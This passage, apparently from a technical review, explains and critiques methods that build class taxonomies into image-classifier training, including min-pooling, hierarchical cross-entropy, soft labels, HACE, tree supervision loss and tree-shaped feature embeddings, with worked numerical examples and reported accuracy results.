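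In this example, the difference loss widens the gap between the cheetah and jaguar scores only slightly faster than the leaf loss does, at a rate of 0.90 compared with 0.87. The advantage grows later in training. Suppose the network gives cheetah a probability of 90% and jaguar 10%. The leaf loss now widens the gap at a rate of only 0.2. Suppose also that subtraction leaves the cats with 74% of the probability, as it does here, and that the jaguar map is the lowest at least as often as the cheetah map. The difference loss then still widens the gap at a rate of at least 0.41. The weight *w*d reduces this rate, but the difference loss can keep separating siblings after the leaf loss has nearly stopped doing so.

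The superclass loss can conflict with the leaf loss. On a picture of a cheetah, the superclass loss raises the jaguar map wherever that map is the lowest of the three, while the leaf loss pushes it down. Goo and colleagues added the difference loss to counter this conflict.

The conflict makes the category units harder to interpret. The felid score is high on a picture of a jaguar only if all the cat maps respond to it, including the cheetah's. The superclass loss therefore trains the cheetah unit to respond to jaguars and leopards as well, which is the opposite of unit alignment. The felid map and the cheetah's difference map are better candidates for units that a person could name, but neither is a hidden unit of the finished network. Inspecting them would require keeping the pooling layers after training, which would add little computation.

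### Accuracy

The main experiments used CIFAR-100 and a version of *Network in Network* with three times the usual number of filters. Goo and colleagues trained it with the dataset's own groups, with a tree clustered from the network's responses, and with the tree learned by Srivastava and Salakhutdinov. They also tested min-pooling without difference-pooling. Top-5 accuracy in the table below is the share of images whose true class was among the network's five best guesses. The last column shows how closely those guesses match the tree, using a measure explained in the next part.

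| Network | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Top-5 accuracy (%) | Hierarchical precision at 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| base network | 67.66 | 89.15 | 71.31 |
| min-pooling only | 67.74 | 87.83 | 79.19 |
| both, dataset's own groups | 69.36 | 89.97 | 79.71 |
| both, clustered tree | 68.82 | 89.34 | 78.18 |
| both, Srivastava and Salakhutdinov's tree | 68.32 | 89.44 | 77.99 |
| ensemble of base networks | 70.58 | 90.67 | 64.82 |
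| ensemble of the three regularised networks | 71.81 | 91.46 | 67.44 |

The best single tree added 1.70 points, or 170 more correct answers on the 10,000 test images. Min-pooling alone added eight correct answers, which is too few to mean anything. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy therefore depends on adding the difference loss. Difference-pooling has no reported result without the superclass loss, so the superclass loss may contribute little to accuracy even when the two are combined.

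The choice of tree had about as much effect as the method did. The gain was 0.66 points with the worst tree and 1.70 with the best. The dataset's own groups gave the best result, although they had reduced accuracy on the full training set when Srivastava and Salakhutdinov applied them to output weights. Their learned tree, which had improved on those groups in their experiment, came last. The best tree may therefore depend on the regulariser. Goo and colleagues give one figure per network and don't report variation between runs, so the order of the three trees is uncertain. They did not try a shuffled taxonomy.

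An ensemble that averages the predictions of the three regularised networks beats an ensemble of base networks by 1.23 points. Goo and colleagues emphasise its 4.15-point gain over a single base network, but an ensemble of base networks gains 2.92 points without any tree. The 1.23-point difference is closer than the 4.15-point one to the gain for single networks.

The size of the base network also matters. That network already scored 67.66%, above the 67.38% that *HD-CNN* achieved with a smaller building block and a category tree. *HD-CNN* also reported that doubling the filters in its building block, without the tree, raised accuracy from 64.73% to 65.74%. Tripling the filters, as the base network does, evidently closed the rest of the gap.

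Places, with its 205 scene categories, had no ready-made taxonomy, so the method used a tree built by clustering. The method raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.04% to 51.14% and *Network in Network*'s from 43.46% to 45.78%. On ImageNet animals, AlexNet's accuracy rose from 66.46% to 67.53% with 398 categories and from 50.82% to 51.91% with 2,266. These consistent gains are encouraging because the datasets are much larger and more varied than CIFAR-100. For the animals, though, Goo and colleagues started with a trained AlexNet and trained it further with the added losses. They do not report results for further training without those losses, and the extra training might account for part of the gain of about one point.

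The method helped most when training images were scarce. Goo and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with 50, 100, 250 and 500 training images per class, using the clustered tree, and found the largest gain, around three points, with 50. In the earlier work on output weights, the benefit of a fixed tree also shrank as the training set grew. A tree encodes which classes resemble each other, and a network with plenty of training images can learn most of that from the images.

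Top-1 accuracy rose by more points than top-5 accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Places, and Goo and colleagues take this as a sign that the improvement comes from distinguishing closely related classes. The inference is weak because top-5 accuracy had less room to rise. On CIFAR-100 with the dataset's own groups, the method removed about 5% of the top-1 errors and nearly 8% of the top-5 errors. On Places, it also removed a larger share of the top-5 errors than of the top-1 errors with both networks. Counting errors within and between superclasses would have shown directly where the improvement came from.

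### Hierarchical precision

Hierarchical precision at *k* is the share of a network's *k* best guesses that are among the *k* classes nearest to the true class in the tree, including the true class itself. This share is averaged over all test images. *DeViSE* (Frome, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the measure to test a network that learned to match images to word vectors.

On the toy tree, the three classes nearest to cheetah are cheetah itself, jaguar and leopard. If a network's top three predictions for a cheetah are cheetah, bus and jaguar, its hierarchical precision at 3 is two thirds. At *k* = 1 the list contains only the true class, so the measure equals ordinary accuracy.

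The measure is easy to interpret at *k* = 5 because CIFAR-100's classes come in groups of five, so the list is the true class and its four siblings. The rise from 71.31% to 79.71% means that about 4.0 of the five best guesses came from the right group, up from 3.6. The rise from 56.64% to 62.33% at *k* = 2 is harder to interpret because all four siblings are equally close, so the score depends on how the program breaks the tie.

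Min-pooling alone produced most of the rise. It brought the score at *k* = 5 to 79.19% but barely changed accuracy, so the improvement was mainly in the lower-ranked guesses. This is consistent with the gradients, since the superclass loss raises siblings together. That may also explain why top-5 accuracy fell by 1.3 points. If all five guesses come from the same wrong group, they cannot include the true class, whereas guesses spread across groups could still include it.

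The ensembles show even more clearly that this measure and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Averaging base networks raised accuracy by 2.92 points but lowered hierarchical precision at 5 from 71.31% to 64.82%. The ensemble of regularised networks was the most accurate, but its hierarchical precision was 67.44%, lower than that of any individual network in the table. Goo and colleagues do not discuss this drop. It would be odd to prefer the single base network for its higher hierarchical precision, since the ensemble gives the right answer more often. The measure also cannot show whether the network's mistakes became milder, because it scores the first five guesses together, whether or not the first is right, and the user may never see the other four.

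Frome and colleagues found a similar divergence on ImageNet. Their network with 500-dimensional word vectors was less accurate than an ordinary classifier (53.2% against 55.6%) but had slightly higher hierarchical precision at 5 (0.352 against 0.342). When they trained it with random vectors instead, its hierarchical precision fell to 0.315. This control tied the improvement to the meaning of the labels. A shuffled taxonomy would have served the same purpose in the min-pooling experiments.

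### What the response maps show

The moth pictures mentioned earlier come from a set in which Goo and colleagues overlaid the leaf, superclass and difference maps on photographs of a few animals. Only the difference maps concentrated on the wing patterns. The leaf maps did not single out distinctive features.

If this is typical, it would be evidence against unit alignment in the finished network, because the leaf maps are the hidden units that remain after training, and they were the less specific ones. Their lower specificity is also expected from the gradients, since the superclass loss trains sibling maps to respond together.

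In another example, the Persian cat is in the same superclass as two dogs, the chow chow and the Pomeranian. The tree for this experiment came from clustering the network's responses. All three animals have thick, fluffy coats, so a person might call the group "fluffy pets", but it is not a category in any ordinary taxonomy of animals. A superclass map that matched this group perfectly would still not match "cat" or "dog".

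Goo and colleagues also used the leaf maps to outline objects in CIFAR-100 photographs. They judged by eye, without a score, that these outlines were tighter than those from the base network, which often included some of the background. Tighter outlines would help someone find out whether a train detector responds to trains or to rails. But a tight outline around a jaguar is no evidence that the map stays inactive when the picture shows a leopard. Testing that would require measuring each map's response to every class, and they report no such measurement.

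### Later use

Other researchers have taken up parts of the idea, but there seems to be no independent replication of the main result. Tang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Propagation Networks for Image Classification*, credit the method with a significant improvement but object that human categories may not be a good way for a convolutional network to divide up images. Their network forms its groups during training. A small branch sorts each image into a few groups, two by default, and passes the group probabilities to later layers as additional feature maps. Three extra losses encourage clear decisions, similar decisions for images of the same class, and an even spread of images across groups. The network therefore needs no category tree, but its groups lack the names that would make them useful to a person.

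Min-pooling also lets a network learn from photographs that have only a superclass label. A picture labelled "felid" cannot provide a leaf loss, but it can provide a superclass loss, whose gradients still reach the cat maps. Researchers later trained networks this way on CIFAR-100 and part of ImageNet, and the coarsely labelled photographs improved recognition of the leaf classes. They compared these networks with one that did not see those photographs, so the gain includes the benefit of more data, and the comparison does not test min-pooling as a regulariser.

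Goo and colleagues released their code with a sample tree and a trained network for CIFAR-100. Anyone who can run the old software could measure how selective that network's maps are without retraining it.

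## Putting the taxonomy into the output loss

Min-pooling adds layers to the network during training. A simpler option is to keep the network as it is and change only the output loss, so that for a picture of a cheetah, the loss penalises probability on "jaguar" less than probability on "bus".

The examples in this section use the toy tree of three cats and two vehicles. Given an image of a cheetah, the network outputs probabilities of 0.4 for cheetah, 0.2 for jaguar, 0.1 for leopard, 0.2 for bus and 0.1 for train. Ordinary cross-entropy is −ln 0.4 = 0.916, regardless of how the network divides the remaining 0.6 among the other four classes.

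### Hierarchical cross-entropy

Picking "cheetah" amounts to choosing cat over vehicle and then cheetah over the other cats. The network gives the cats a total probability of 0.7 and cheetah 0.4, so the probability of cheetah given cat is 0.4/0.7 = 0.571. The cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the product 0.7 × 0.571, so it splits into −ln 0.7 = 0.357 for the first choice and −ln 0.571 = 0.560 for the second. The first choice accounts for 39% of the loss.

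Hierarchical cross-entropy (HXE), one of the two losses that Bertinetto and colleagues propose, gives each decision its own weight:

HXE = −Σ exp(−α × depth) × ln P(category given its parent)

The sum runs over the categories on the path from the root to the true class, excluding the root. Felid has depth 1 and cheetah depth 2. With α = 0.5, their weights are 0.607 and 0.368. The loss is therefore 0.216 + 0.206 = 0.422, and the family decision now accounts for 51% of it.

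When α is 0, every weight is 1 and HXE is ordinary cross-entropy. As α grows, the decisions near the root outweigh all the others, until the loss has almost no penalty for mistaking one kind of cat for another. Bertinetto and colleagues tried values between 0.1 and 0.9. The effect of a given α depends heavily on the depth of the tree. With α = 0.5, the top decision counts 1.6 times as much as the bottom one on the toy tree, but about 400 times as much as the deepest one on their ImageNet tree, which has height 13. With α = 0.1, the ImageNet ratio is 3.3.

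Garg, Sani and Anand (2022) show in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* that the same loss can be written as a weighted sum of ordinary cross-entropies, one for each level of the tree. In the example, HXE equals 0.368 × (−ln 0.4) for the leaf plus 0.239 × (−ln 0.7) for the superclass, which again comes to 0.422.

Urbani, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) use this form in *Harnessing Superclasses for Learning from Hierarchical Databases* to prove that HXE is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the average loss is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities. Suppose 60% of the photographs with a certain blurry look show cheetahs and 40% show jaguars. The best output for such a photograph is 0.6 for cheetah and 0.4 for jaguar, whatever the value of α. However, α does change which errors training prioritises, which matters because real networks never reach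 the ideal output.

The proof requires the weights on every path from root to leaf to have the same sum. An unweighted sum of the cross-entropies at all levels breaks this condition if some classes have more ancestors than others, which is a practical concern with WordNet. The classes with more ancestors would then count for more, and the network would learn to overestimate their probabilities.

### Soft labels

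The other loss in *Making Better Mistakes* keeps ordinary cross-entropy but changes the target. Normally the target is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, which is known as a one-hot label. A soft label gives every class a share that shrinks with its distance from the true class:

target ∝ exp(−β × LCA height / height of the tree)

For a cheetah, the scaled distance is 0 to itself, 0.5 to the other cats and 1 to the vehicles. With β = 5, the exponentials are 1, 0.082 and 0.0067. Dividing by their sum gives targets of about 0.85 for cheetah, 0.07 for each of the other cats and 0.006 for each vehicle. The loss multiplies each target by minus the logarithm of the predicted probability and sums the results, giving 1.073 here. Predictions that match the targets exactly still give a loss of 0.569, so the values can't be compared directly with those of the other losses.

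A very large β gives the one-hot label. At β = 0 every class has the same target, so the network can learn nothing from it. Bertinetto and colleagues tried values between 4 and 30. If the tree is flat, with every class directly under the root, soft labels reduce to label smoothing, which takes a little of the target from the true class and spreads it evenly over the others.

The tree's depth also affects these targets. On a tree of height 13, siblings are only 1/13 apart, so with β = 5 each sibling's target is 68% as large as the true class's, compared with 8% on the toy tree. If 300 of the taller tree's 608 classes share only the root with the true class, these distant classes together have twice the true class's target.

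Unlike HXE, soft labels change the ideal answer. Suppose a picture is a bus with probability 0.4, a cheetah with 0.3 and a jaguar with 0.3, and siblings get 68% of the true class's target. Each cat's target also draws on the other's probability, so the target for cheetah is proportional to 0.3 + 0.68 × 0.3 ≈ 0.50, compared with 0.40 for bus (assuming all three classes have similar numbers of near neighbours). The loss therefore trains the network to answer "cheetah" although a bus is more likely. This would make its mistakes milder but more frequent, which fits the trade-off Bertinetto and colleagues measured.

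They suggest that a soft label can represent the uncertainty of a human labeller who might confuse related classes. But the soft label depends only on the class, so a sharp portrait of a cheetah gets the same label as a blurry photo of one in the distance.

### Hierarchy-aware cross-entropy

Hierarchy-aware cross-entropy (HACE) is a more recent proposal by Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026), in *When Labels Have Structure*. It changes both the prediction and the target, as follows:

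1. Give the output layer one output for every category in the tree, including the superclasses, and apply softmax to all of them together.
2. Add the probabilities up the tree, so that each category's total includes everything below it.
3. Spread the target along the path from the true class to the root. The leaf keeps a fraction *d*, called the dilution, its parent gets *d*(1 − *d*), the next ancestor *d*(1 − *d*)², and so on. The root receives whatever is left.
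4. Compute the cross-entropy between the spread target and the totals.

Suppose for now that the superclass outputs have no probability of their own. The totals are then 0.4 for cheetah, 0.7 for felid and 1 for the root. With *d* = 0.6, the target is 0.6 on cheetah, 0.24 on felid and 0.16 on the root. The loss is 0.6 × 0.916 + 0.24 × 0.357 = 0.635. The root adds nothing because its total is always 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

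Both changes are needed when the labels are only leaf classes. If the target stays one-hot, the loss never includes the total felid probability. If the target is spread but probabilities aren't summed up the tree, "cheetah" and "felid" compete, and the network can raise one's probability only by lowering the other's.

The extra outputs are less useful than they seem for someone who wants named units. Moving probability from the felid output to the cheetah output raises the cheetah total and leaves the felid total unchanged, so the loss is lowest when the felid output has no probability. Training therefore eventually suppresses the felid output, even on pictures of felids.

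With *d* = 1, the whole target stays on the leaf, as in ordinary cross-entropy. As *d* approaches 0, nearly all of the target moves to the root, where it has no effect, and the loss fades away. The ratio between the leaf and felid weights approaches 1 to 1, so HACE never gives the superclass more weight than the leaf. HXE does so on the toy tree once α exceeds 0.69. (Chan and colleagues describe HXE's weights as decaying towards the root, but the formula in *Making Better Mistakes* makes them decay towards the leaves.)

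If all leaves have the same depth, HACE is nearly the same as the loss that Urbani and colleagues proposed two years earlier. Their loss also adds probabilities up the tree, and it gives each category *q* times the weight of its parent. HACE corresponds to *q* = 1/(1 − *d*), apart from the overall scale and the extra outputs. The dilutions that Chan and colleagues tested, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, correspond to *q* = 1.25, 2 and 3.3. Urbani and colleagues reported results for *q* = 1.2 and for *q* = 0.9, which gives superclasses slightly more weight than their children.

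The two losses differ when leaf classes have different depths. Urbani and colleagues adjust the weights so that every path has the same total, whereas HACE puts a larger share on the root for shallow classes. On NABirds, the perching birds have four levels and the other birds three. In HACE with *d* = 0.2, the part of the target that affects training is 0.59 for perching birds and 0.49 for the rest, so a photograph of a sparrow counts for about a fifth more than one of a duck.

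The dilution also shrinks the gradient from the leaf, to 60% of its usual size when *d* = 0.6. Chan and colleagues therefore compared HACE with ordinary cross-entropy at matched learning rates. Their results are in the section on separating the effect of the taxonomy.

### What the three losses do to the scores

A simple way to check whether a loss takes the tree into account is to swap the probabilities of two wrong classes and see if the loss changes. If leopard rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and bus falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the cats' total probability rises from 0.7 to 0.8, while the true class stays at 0.4.

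| Loss | Original prediction | Leopard and bus swapped |
|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| HXE, α = 0.5 | 0.422 | 0.390 |
| soft labels, β = 5 | 1.073 | 1.029 |
| HACE, *d* = 0.6 | 0.635 | 0.603 |

Training uses the gradients rather than these totals, so the next table shows how strongly each loss pushes each score up or down for the original prediction. The rows for HXE and HACE are rescaled so that the weights on the leaf and the superclass add up to 1.

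| Loss | cheetah | jaguar | leopard | bus | train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | +0.60 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| HXE, α = 0.5 | +0.43 | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| soft labels, β = 5 | +0.45 | −0.13 | −0.03 | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| HACE, *d* = 0.6 | +0.48 | −0.12 | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

All three losses lower the vehicles' scores about as strongly as cross-entropy does, but they lower the other cats' scores less and can even raise them. With these settings, HXE raises the jaguar's score on a picture of a cheetah whenever the cats' total probability is below 0.39, and HACE does so below 0.29. In a network with hundreds of classes, a small family starts training far below either threshold, so HXE and HACE first raise the whole family's scores, then separate the siblings once the network recognises the family. Throughout training, soft labels raise the score of any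 sibling whose probability is below 0.07.

### Separate classifiers for superclasses

HXE calculates the probability of felid from the leaf probabilities. Another approach gives the superclasses a separate classifier, called a head, which takes the same hidden features as input but has its own weights. *Your "Flamingo" is My "Bird"* (Chang, Pang and colleagues, 2020) used one head for each level of the tree, and its loss was a weighted sum of their cross-entropies. Setting the weight of the superclass terms to zero leaves ordinary cross-entropy, while setting the weight of the leaf term to zero makes the network learn only the superclasses.

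Suppose that the felid head outputs 0.8 for the cheetah picture. With equal weights, the total loss is 0.916 + 0.223 = 1.139. The two heads disagree slightly, since the leaf probabilities imply 0.7 for felid. One head could even predict cheetah while the other predicts vehicle, because the heads share features but the loss has no term linking their outputs.

Medical researchers still use such heads and handle the inconsistency in different ways. *Hierarchical Classification for Improved Histopathology Image Analysis* (2026) adds a consistency loss. *Radiomics-Integrated Deep Learning with Hierarchical Loss for Osteosarcoma Histology Classification* (2026) uses one head to separate tumour from other tissue and another to separate viable from non-viable tumour. It multiplies their outputs, so the probability of viable tumour cannot exceed the probability of tumour. On the toy tree, this method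 would multiply the 0.8 probability of felid by the 0.571 probability of cheetah given felid, for a cheetah probability of 0.457.

Bertinetto and colleagues considered the same design for HXE, with a separate softmax for each group of siblings, but preferred a single softmax over the leaf classes. The single softmax lets people use the trained network without the tree, and it gave better results on all their measures.

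The heads may also compete for the hidden features. According to *Semantics-Aware Hierarchical Consensus Learning for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2025), a loss at every level can reduce performance at the finest one, and Chang and colleagues observed this on photographs of birds. They responded by dividing the 600 units of their last hidden layer equally among the levels of the tree. In a tree with three levels, order, family and species each get a block of 200. The species head reads only its own block, the family head reads the family and species blocks, and the order head reads all three. During training, however, each head's loss changes only the features in its own block, so the coarse heads can use the finer features without altering them.

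### The tree supervision loss

A neural-backed decision tree turns the last layer of an ordinary classifier into a series of decisions, such as choosing between animal and vehicle, then choosing the kind of animal. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) trains it with an added term, the tree supervision loss. A superclass's score is the average of its leaf classes' scores. At each branching point, softmax converts the children's scores into probabilities, and a leaf's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. The tree supervision loss is the cross-entropy of these leaf probabilities.

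The logarithms of the probabilities in the running example can serve as scores, because softmax turns them back into the same probabilities. The scores average −1.61 for the three cats and −1.96 for the two vehicles, so applying softmax to these averages gives felid a probability of 0.586 instead of 0.7. The path probability of cheetah is 0.586 × 0.571 = 0.335, and the loss is 1.094.

The difference between averaging scores and adding probabilities matters when the network is confident. Suppose that cheetah scores 6 and every other class 0. Ordinary softmax gives cheetah a probability of 0.99, and adding up the cats gives felid 0.995, so one high cat score is enough to bring the HXE loss close to zero. The average cat score, however, is only 2, which gives felid a probability of just 0.88. The tree supervision loss therefore keeps raising all three cat scores, including the jaguar's, on a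 picture of an obvious cheetah. Min-pooling is stricter, because every cat score must be high for the felid score to be high. With maps of a single position, the felid score here would be 0, the same as the vehicle score, and felid would get a probability of 0.5.

The full loss is a weighted sum of ordinary cross-entropy and the tree term. Wan and colleagues start the tree term's weight at zero and raise it steadily during training, to 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 5 on ImageNet, while lowering the weight of cross-entropy. They found that the tree term slows learning if it is strong at the start, when the classes' output weights are still close to random. If the tree term's weight is zero or the tree is flat, only ordinary cross-entropy remains.

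They also describe a "hard" variant, which averages the cross-entropies of the individual decisions, and report that it performs worse. But the negative logarithm of a product is the sum of the negative logarithms of its factors, so for a one-hot label the two variants differ only by a constant multiple. Any difference in accuracy would have to come from how the researchers weighted or implemented them.

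Wan and colleagues build the tree from the trained network by clustering the output weights of the classes, and they name each branching point after the most specific WordNet category that covers its leaves. These names can be wrong in the same way as the label on a rail detector. One of their trees, built for ten classes of animals and vehicles, sent 88% of seashore photographs to a branch for vehicles against a blue background, although the photographs showed no vehicles. To test a name, they send pictures from unfamiliar classes through the branching point and count how many take the expected branch. This test is sensible, but it evaluates a decision that depends on all the hidden units together.

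### What reaches the hidden layers

The push on the last hidden layer is the sum of all the classes' output weight vectors, each multiplied by the push on that class's score. On the cheetah picture, HXE pushes the features away from the jaguar's weights less than half as hard as cross-entropy does, but away from the bus's weights just as hard. Under HXE, the features of cat pictures should therefore move away from those of vehicles together and separate from one another more slowly than under cross-entropy.

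Soft labels have a more lasting effect because they fix the gaps between scores. With β = 5, the ideal score for cheetah on a picture of a cheetah is 2.5 higher than the score for jaguar and 5 higher than the score for bus. If we treat a picture's five scores as coordinates, shifted so that they add up to zero, the ideal point for a cheetah is 3.5 from the one for a jaguar and 8.2 from the one for a bus. Since the scores come directly from the hidden features, the features have to reflect some of that arrangement.

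Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, study an idealised network whose last hidden features can take any value and which trains on squared error instead of cross-entropy. With one-hot labels and equally many images per class, all images of a class end up at a single point, and the points for different classes are equally far apart, so the similarity between cheetah and jaguar is lost. The labels influence this arrangement, and Massion and colleagues conjecture that the classes end up equally spaced only if their labels are. Soft labels from a tree are not equally spaced, so they should leave a trace of the tree in the features.

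Real networks don't collapse so completely. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) describes a network trained on ten classes merged into five. Its last hidden layer still contained finer clusters within the merged classes, so both the images and the labels shape the feature space.

None of the losses in this section assigns a category to a particular unit, because each depends only on the scores, which stay the same if the features and output weights rotate together. The solution of the idealised network doesn't determine the rotation of the features either, as in the linear network that Saxe and colleagues analysed. A real network is less free to rotate, since most designs set negative activities to zero in each unit separately. This restriction may help to explain why ordinary training produces some units that people can name, but it doesn't depend on the tree.

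The five-unit layer from the first section makes the same point without a rotation. None of its units matches a category, yet it can fit the soft labels perfectly. These output weights do it:

| Score | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| jaguar | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| leopard | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| bus | −1.5 | −4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
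| train | −4 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A cheetah switches on units 1, 2 and 3. The resulting scores are 0 for cheetah, −2.5 for jaguar and leopard, and −5 for bus and train, and softmax turns these into exactly the targets for β = 5. The outputs for the other four classes also match their targets. The soft-label loss would therefore produce no gradient to change this layer, even though unit 1 fires for three cats and a bus.

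Networks with one feature map per class are an exception, because their output loss acts on units that already have a category. But soft labels train the cheetah map to respond more to a jaguar than to a bus, which makes it less selective, much as the superclass loss does in min-pooling.

The blocks that Chang and colleagues use come closest to giving hidden units a fixed meaning, since each unit belongs to one level of the tree. But a unit in the species block isn't assigned to any particular species. Rotating that block's 200 units among themselves, and rotating the weights applied to them to match, would leave every head's output unchanged.

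## Shaping the feature space to follow the tree

Soft labels give the last hidden layer's feature space a tree-like arrangement only indirectly, through the scores. Other methods directly specify the distances or angles between classes in that space.

### Fixed class vectors

Barz and Denzler (2018), in *Hierarchy-based Image Embeddings for Semantic Image Retrieval*, wanted to improve image search. A search with a photograph of a poodle should return other poodles first, then other dogs, then other animals. They give every class a target vector before training begins, and the network learns to place each image at its class's target. All targets have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between two of them equals the classes' similarity in the tree:

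cosine = 1 − LCA height / height of the tree

Two vectors have a cosine of 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On the toy tree, the cosine is 0.5 for two cats and 0 for a cat and a vehicle. The targets are therefore a distance of 1 apart within a family and 1.41 apart across families.

The algorithm places the classes one at a time. The first gets a 1 on the first unit and 0 elsewhere. Each later class gets the values that produce the right cosine with every class already placed, then a positive value on one new unit to bring its length to 1. The toy tree needs five units:

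| Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| jaguar | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| leopard | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| bus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| train | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

The loss is 1 minus the cosine between the image's features and its class's target. A cheetah picture whose features align with the jaguar's target has a loss of 0.5, and one whose features align with the bus's target has a loss of 1. A second version adds an ordinary classifier on top, with a weight of 0.1 on its cross-entropy.

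Like most taxonomy regularisers, the method needs a strict tree, in which each category has only one parent. WordNet classes a golf cart as both a vehicle and golf equipment, so its target would have to be close to the targets for both cars and golf balls, which are far apart.

Barz and Denzler scored a search by adding up the tree similarities of its results and dividing by the highest possible total. Averaged over the first 250 results on ImageNet, the score rose from 0.71 with an ordinary classifier's features to 0.82 with the combined loss. That gain is unsurprising, since the score is based on much the same similarities that defined the targets.

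The effect on accuracy varied. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.2% with the combined loss and to 49.0% with the cosine loss alone. One possible reason is that siblings are hard to separate in a tall tree. At height 13, the cosine between siblings can be as high as 0.92, an angle of only 23 degrees. On NABirds, the accuracy of a network trained from scratch rose from 33.4% to 59.5%. Most of this improvement probably came from tighter classes, since center loss, which pulls images of the same class together and uses no tree, reached 56.1%.

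### Correlating feature distances with tree distances

Fixed targets dictate every angle. Zeng, Tachet des Combes and Zhao (2023), in *Learning Structured Representations by Embedding Class Hierarchy*, ask for less. Their regulariser only rewards feature distances that rise and fall with tree distances, and it leaves the positions of the classes to training:

total loss = cross-entropy − λ × cophenetic correlation

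The cophenetic correlation is the Pearson correlation, across all pairs of classes, between the number of steps separating two classes in the tree and the distance between their average features. Statisticians introduced the measure in 1962 to compare clustering trees.

Suppose a layer has two units, and the average features are (0, 0) for cheetah, (1.5, 2) for jaguar, (3, 0) for leopard, (0, 4) for bus and (3, 4) for train. The jaguar is then as far from the vehicles as from the other cats.

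| Pairs | Tree distance | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| cheetah–jaguar, jaguar–leopard | 2 | 2.5 |
| cheetah–leopard, bus–train | 2 | 3 |
| jaguar–bus, jaguar–train | 4 | 2.5 |
| cheetah–bus, leopard–train | 4 | 4 |
| cheetah–train, leopard–bus | 4 | 5 |

The tree distances average 3.2 and the feature distances 3.4. Multiplying each pair's two deviations from these averages and adding up the products gives 5.2. The squared deviations add up to 9.6 for the tree and 9.4 for the features, so the correlation is 5.2/√(9.6 × 9.4) = 0.55. Moving the jaguar to (1.5, 0), between the other two cats, raises the correlation to 0.88.

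Correlation does not depend on the scale of the distances or on a constant added to all of them. In the five-unit layer from the first section, classes are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart within a family and √3 ≈ 1.73 apart across families. The gap is modest, but the correlation is exactly 1, so the regulariser would not change that layer, although none of its units matches a category.

Zeng and colleagues set λ to 1 and compute the correlation on each training batch, using only the classes that appear in it. If those classes all belong to one superclass, the tree distances don't vary and the correlation is undefined, so the program sets it to 0. The extra computation is small. The regulariser can be combined with HXE, soft labels or separate heads, and in each case it made the features follow the tree more closely.

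Zeng and colleagues report better test accuracy on leaf classes and superclasses across their datasets, sometimes by more than one point. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their tree grouped the digits into odd and even. This grouping does not follow how the digits look, since a 3 looks more like an 8 than like a 1, so visual similarity within the groups can hardly explain a gain there. They also describe the resulting features as more interpretable, by which they mean that related classes lie closer together, a property of the whole feature space.

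Later versions change how the regulariser measures distance between classes. An average can misrepresent a class that has several distinct forms. If half the bus pictures show red double-deckers and half show yellow school buses, the average may fall where there are no buses. *Learning Structured Representations by Embedding Class Hierarchy with Fast Optimal Transport* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one class's cloud of points into another's.

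Sinha, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Structured Representations with Hyperbolic Embeddings*, use hyperbolic space because ordinary (Euclidean) distance can distort a hierarchy. The toy tree shows the problem once superclasses have their own points. Each cat is one step from felid and two steps from every other cat. Two cats can be placed on opposite sides of the felid point, but a third can't be opposite both of them, however many units the layer has. Trees fit in hyperbolic space with far less distortion because the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of categories grows with depth in a tree.

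The basic idea is still in use. *Learning Hierarchical Knowledge in Text-Rich Networks with Taxonomy-Informed Representation Learning* (2026) applies a cophenetic loss to networks of linked texts, using a taxonomy built by clustering.

### Aligning classifiers at different levels

The separate superclass heads described in the previous section can make contradictory predictions. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* adds three losses that link such heads, and trains only the leaf head on the true labels.

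The consistency loss compares each head with the next finer one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the leaf head's probabilities for the three cats add up to 0.7 and the felid head outputs 0.8, the loss is the divergence between (0.7, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.2), which is 0.007.

The margin loss penalises pairs of images from different superclasses if their predictions differ by less than a set margin. Garg and colleagues set the margin to 3.0, but the formula they give measures the difference as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. No pair can therefore meet the margin, and the loss keeps pushing the predictions apart.

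The geometric loss acts on the heads' weights, turning the felid head's weight vector towards the sum of the cheetah, jaguar and leopard vectors. Because the heads share one set of features, a feature direction that raises the felid score should also raise the three cats' scores.

On CIFAR-100, the full method left the error at 22.27% and lowered mistake severity from 2.35 to 2.24. In a separate comparison of the losses, the consistency loss alone barely changed severity (2.36, compared with 2.37 for cross-entropy), and adding the geometric loss lowered it to 2.24. The benefit was more evenly spread on iNaturalist.

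Garg and colleagues also tested conditional risk minimisation, which leaves an ordinary network unchanged and uses its probabilities to rank the classes by expected tree distance from the truth. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the average LCA height of the network's five best guesses from 2.24 to 1.11, compared with 1.41 for the hierarchy-aware features without this correction. A good score on this measure therefore doesn't show that the feature space follows the tree.

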